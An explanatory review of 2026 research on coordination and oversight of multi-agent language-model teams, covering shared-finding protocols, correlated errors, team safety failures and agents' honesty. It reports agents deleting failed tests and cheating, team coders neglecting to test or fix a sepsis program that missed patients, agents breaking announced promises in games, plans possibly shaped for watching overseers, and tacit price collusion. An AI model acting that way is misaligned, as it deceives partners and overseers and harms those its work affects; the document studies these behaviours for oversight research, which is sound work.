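If agents use information they find when they need it but lose track of what a partner told them earlier, software could deliver the information at the right moment. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a protocol of this kind. A leader divides a software project among three workers, who can't message each other and communicate only through two kinds of record.

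The first is a finding tied to a piece of code. A worker might record that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. When another worker opens that function, the software also shows it the note. The note's author can attach a small test, which the software runs before passing the note on.

The second is a contract, which states how other code can call a function or class and what it will return. The software creates a placeholder from the contract so that other workers can start building on it, and later checks the finished code against the contract. If the contract changes, workers who have registered that they depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version. Under this rule, B couldn't have finished until it had read about A's change to `edit_file`, although B would still have had to fix its own code.

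Xue and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole program from a description. On average, a single agent passed 47.1% of the tests. Three workers who could send free-form messages passed about 41%, even though the models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. With the new protocol, they passed 52.1%. When workers couldn't see each other's unfinished code and a manager merged it, they passed about 48%.

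With Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model, the protocol had little advantage over a single agent, scoring 70% against 71% on one benchmark and 68% against 65% on another. Across all the models, it produced 46% more text than a single agent. The researchers removed messages and added the automatic checks at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. Testing a team with both messages and checks would show whether the messages do any harm.

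Agents still left many of their partners' findings unused. In logs of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI judge estimated that workers used 36% of the findings they received. Workers didn't necessarily ignore the rest, because the software matches findings to files and some would have been irrelevant to the job. Findings that had passed an attached test made up 71% of those delivered but 88% of those used, so workers used about 45% of the tested findings and 15% of the others. This fits the suggestion by Khatua and colleagues that agents discount claims they can't check, but findings that are easy to test may also be more useful.

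In 54% of those Opus 4.6 projects, the contract checks also caught at least one worker submitting code that didn't match its own contract. In a team that relied on messages, a partner might have learned of the mismatch only when the combined program failed.

Du and colleagues measured more directly what such enforcement adds. They gave new teams running on GPT-5.6 Terra rules that earlier teams had developed, such as having a second agent review any change to code that others depend on. Teams without the rules scored 25.4% on tests of how their programs behaved. Teams that received the rules as text scored 34.6%, and teams whose software also acted on them scored 41.2%. The agents evidently followed the rules less reliably than the software did.

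## What the failures mean for coordination and oversight

Developers often add a second or third agent so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make mistakes on the same cases. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured this with a version of Hanabi in which each of four players reads hints in one of two ways. For some players, a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep these cards". For the others, the meanings are swapped. To give a useful hint, a player has to work out from earlier moves how the teammate will read it.

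The researchers showed language models the public record of the first two rounds of 250 games and asked how each player interpreted hints. They then formed teams by using three separate answers from one model as the three observers of a teammate. The table covers only teammates who had already received a hint, because the others had given no evidence of how they interpreted hints.

| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
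|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% |
| Three different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but all three of its copies were wrong together more than half as often as all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. If one observer is wrong with probability *q*, then *n* independent observers are all wrong with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Solving for *n* with each model's two rates shows that three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to only 1.11.

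The better model had mostly stopped making errors that only some of its copies made, and nearly all of them made the errors that remained. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons badly, since three perfect reasoners who read the same misleading record would also all be wrong. But another copy reading the same record still adds little protection. Letting Opus 5.5 think much longer didn't help either. Teams of different Claude models failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5, even though their members were less accurate on average.

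### When shared mistakes hurt and when they help

Beaumaster and Schrater explain the effect with two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If the errors always happen together, both figures are 20%.

| What causes the loss | Loss with independent errors | Loss with shared errors |
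|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs have to be wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Either belief being wrong is enough | 36% | 20% |

The first row describes agents who can cover for each other, such as two reviewers who each get a chance to stop a bad change. These teams fail five times as often when the agents make the same errors. The second row describes a chain in which every agent has to be right, which works better when all the mistakes fall in the same few cases.

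The Hanabi experiments support the first row. When the researchers planted wrong beliefs in simulated teams, sharing them among all observers removed 17 to 35% of the achievable benefit in games with at least two lives, because nobody was left to save an important card. They expected shared errors to help in games with one life, where a single misreading can end everything, but the two effects cancelled out. Their better evidence for the second row comes from human forecasters. Three forecasters from the most accurate third were all right on 64.5% of questions, compared with 55.5% if their errors had been independent. (The researchers combined separate forecasts to get this figure, so it doesn't describe teams that worked together.)

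### Testing the deployment instead of the model

Since accuracy is 80% in every cell of that table, an accuracy threshold can't tell a developer whether to trust a model in a particular job. Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test they call the Blind-Spot Gate. It needs a simulator in which a developer can plant wrong beliefs. The developer replays the same games with every belief right, then with one wrong belief, then with two, and separately measures which errors the model makes and which ones it makes together. The expected benefit of acting on the model's beliefs is then roughly

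B = b<sub>0</sub> + Σ q<sub>u</sub> c<sub>u</sub> + Σ q<sub>uv</sub> I<sub>uv</sub>.

Here b<sub>0</sub> is the benefit when every belief is right, q<sub>u</sub> is how often belief *u* is wrong, and c<sub>u</sub> is how much the benefit changes when only *u* is wrong. For each pair of beliefs *u* and *v*, q<sub>uv</sub> is how often both are wrong, and I<sub>uv</sub> is the extra change when they are wrong together. A cautious team that doesn't act on such beliefs has a benefit of 0, so the developer should go ahead only if B is above 0.

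Suppose each of two observers is wrong 20% of the time, and their team gains 1 point if at least one is right and loses 5 if both are wrong. Only a double error lowers the score, by 6 points. If the errors are independent, B is 1 − 0.04 × 6 = 0.76. If the observers always err together, B is 1 − 0.20 × 6 = −0.2, so the gate would reject the team even though its members are just as accurate.

The researchers tried the gate on 57 combinations of language-model team, task and penalty for error. On average, an accuracy threshold approved 3.2 clearly harmful deployments in each trial, and the gate approved none. The gate also rejected more deployments that would have helped, 9.3 compared with 7.5 for the threshold. Once about 80 games were available, letting the team play and measuring the result worked better than the gate.

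The gate checks errors only in pairs, so it can go wrong when a model makes many related errors at once. It also requires a list of the beliefs that matter and a way to plant false ones. That is easy in Hanabi, but it is hard to see how to do it for a team writing software. A simpler precaution may carry over more easily. In Hanabi, a program that held back risky hints until it had some evidence about the teammate did better than the cautious team in all 30 conditions tested.

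### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Extra agents can't catch a problem that none of them looks for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

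The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable model tested), about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from its capability or from its results on one task.

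To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When Mythos Preview agents in teams discovered this, they were less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

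This is only a statistical association, because the researchers didn't control which teams ran the tests. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. Each coder in these basic teams did its own part, and often no agent examined the result. The coders couldn't message each other, so they weren't ignoring a partner's warning.

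The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how many points each added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models.

| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Shared safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

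The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's code. Using both the safety lead and the document worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

The document raised the sepsis score without making agents test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder more cautious about its own part. Catching more cases also meant spending more, so the higher score counts as better only because they treat the single agent's choice as the right one.

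### Agents that barely adapt to each other

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs of influence on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Their data cover about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch in January 2026 to 8 February.

The researchers used a small language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar content. They then took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten moved towards the earlier posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. On average, they moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The researchers also compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on somebody else's post. The later posts were no closer to that post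 than to a random post from the same day.

These measures show that agents' subjects and wording didn't shift, on average, towards what they had read or what had earned votes, but the agents may still have learned something. For example, an agent could read a warning about some software and stop using it, yet keep posting about the same subjects. The agents may also have had little freedom to change. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), each agent's human owner writes files that determine what the agent believes and which topics it discusses.

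Text measures can also suggest influence where there is none. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days and found that posts within many specialised communities grew more alike, but agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not. The communities changed because their membership changed, as new agents already wrote like the community they joined and those that fitted in stayed active slightly longer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced most of the viral trends it examined to accounts that showed signs of human involvement.

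To measure influence properly, researchers have to control what an agent reads and then record what it does. Vaid did this in experiments on the spread of cheating and found large effects, so the Moltbook result doesn't mean agents are generally immune to each other.

### Does correcting one agent correct the others?

Suppose several agents share a channel, and an overseer uses it to tell agent A to stop deleting failed tests. The overseer might expect B and C, who can read the message, to stop as well. There is an argument against relying on this:

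1. The correction changes what B does only if B receives it, concludes that it also applies to B, and acts on that conclusion.
2. Agents often fail to act on other information that they share.
3. A correction addressed to A is similar enough to that information for the same failures to occur.
4. Therefore, an overseer can't assume that correcting A will also bind B and C.

The first premise only describes what has to happen. Experiments support the second. Agents in CooperBench built on code that a partner had told them was changing. In Vaid's audit experiment, most agents still cheated after seeing that a teammate had been penalised for cheating. In the sepsis task, every coder received the safety document, but the teams didn't test more.

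The third premise is an extrapolation, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an overseer corrects one agent while others watch. In the closest case, Vaid's audit, the visible penalty did make cheating less common. A direct instruction from an overseer might influence agents more than an entry in a file. B might also have a good reason not to apply the correction to itself, for instance if deleting outdated tests is B's job.

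An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same correction to A privately, to A in the shared channel, or to everyone by name, and then counting how often B deletes a test. Even without that experiment, it is reasonable for the overseer not to assume that the correction will spread, because sending it to every agent takes very little effort.

### Are stated beliefs a guide to action?

An overseer might also ask an agent what it believes and use the answer to predict what it will do. The argument against relying on this goes as follows:

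1. A stated belief is useful for this purpose only if the agent's actions fit it.
2. In several experiments, agents' actions did not fit their stated beliefs.
3. The agents that overseers need to watch resemble the ones in those experiments.
4. Therefore, stated beliefs are a weak guide to what an agent will do.

The poker experiments support the second premise, since small models often acted against their stated beliefs, and their internal states often encoded more accurate beliefs than their answers did. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a related problem in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. The decisions helped predict who had the disease even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so the models had information that their stated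 probabilities left out. For the strongest models, though, the decisions added little.

The third premise is therefore the weak point, and newer evidence counts against it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including the hidden-role game Werewolf. Some questions were about probabilities, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. Others required a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. The researchers assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on a single number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

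For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The argument therefore doesn't hold as a general claim, because it fails for the strongest models in this kind of test. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the models had no reason to mislead anyone. Applying the result to an agent that gains from hiding its plans would be another extrapolation.

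### When it is wise to discount what others say

Agents mislead each other when they benefit from it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill. Everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each person does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order.

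GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game, but only 15.3% of the time in one where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort. Across the six games, Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that is honest in one setting will be honest in another.

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, the agent's private plan had already described the break more than 90% of the time. The plan was therefore a good guide to what the agent would do, even though the announcement was a very poor one. The plan might be a somewhat worse guide in other settings, because in this experiment the prompt for the final choice repeated the plan to the agent. Agents might also write different plans if they expected an overseer to read them.

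In mixed groups, agents that discounted announcements earned more. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while the others earned 2.62. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

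These gaps lasted for all ten rounds, even though the agents saw every broken promise. The software may have contributed to this. In the printed prompts, an agent sees its notes on whom to trust when it makes its private plan. When it makes its final choice, it sees the others' new promises but not its notes.

Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt anyone. In all-Llama groups, nearly every agent announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and the agents averaged 2.99 points. Honest announcements also don't guarantee cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they began by falsely promising to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and their stated trust in each other rose, although they still earned only 2 points.

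An agent that ignores a partner's message is not always making a mistake. Doubting a true message broke the program in CooperBench, where the partners shared a goal, but believing a false one left agents worse off in the Diner's Dilemma. Training agents simply to believe each other more would help in situations like CooperBench and do harm in ones like the Diner's Dilemma.

### What better readers could do with the skill

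Training agents to read each other's moves more accurately also has risks. An agent that can predict how a partner will interpret an announcement can choose a false one that the partner is likely to believe. The mixed Diner's Dilemma groups show how much an agent can gain at a partner's expense, although GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive meal regardless and so didn't need to read Llama's moves accurately.

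Tacit collusion is another risk. Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages if each infers from past prices that a rival will respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. The high prices that Fish and colleagues observed fit this pattern. Agents that read their rivals better may also collude more, but no experiment described here tests this. Researchers could take a model trained to infer partners' intentions in Hanabi, have copies of it set prices against each other, and compare those prices with the ones the model set before training.
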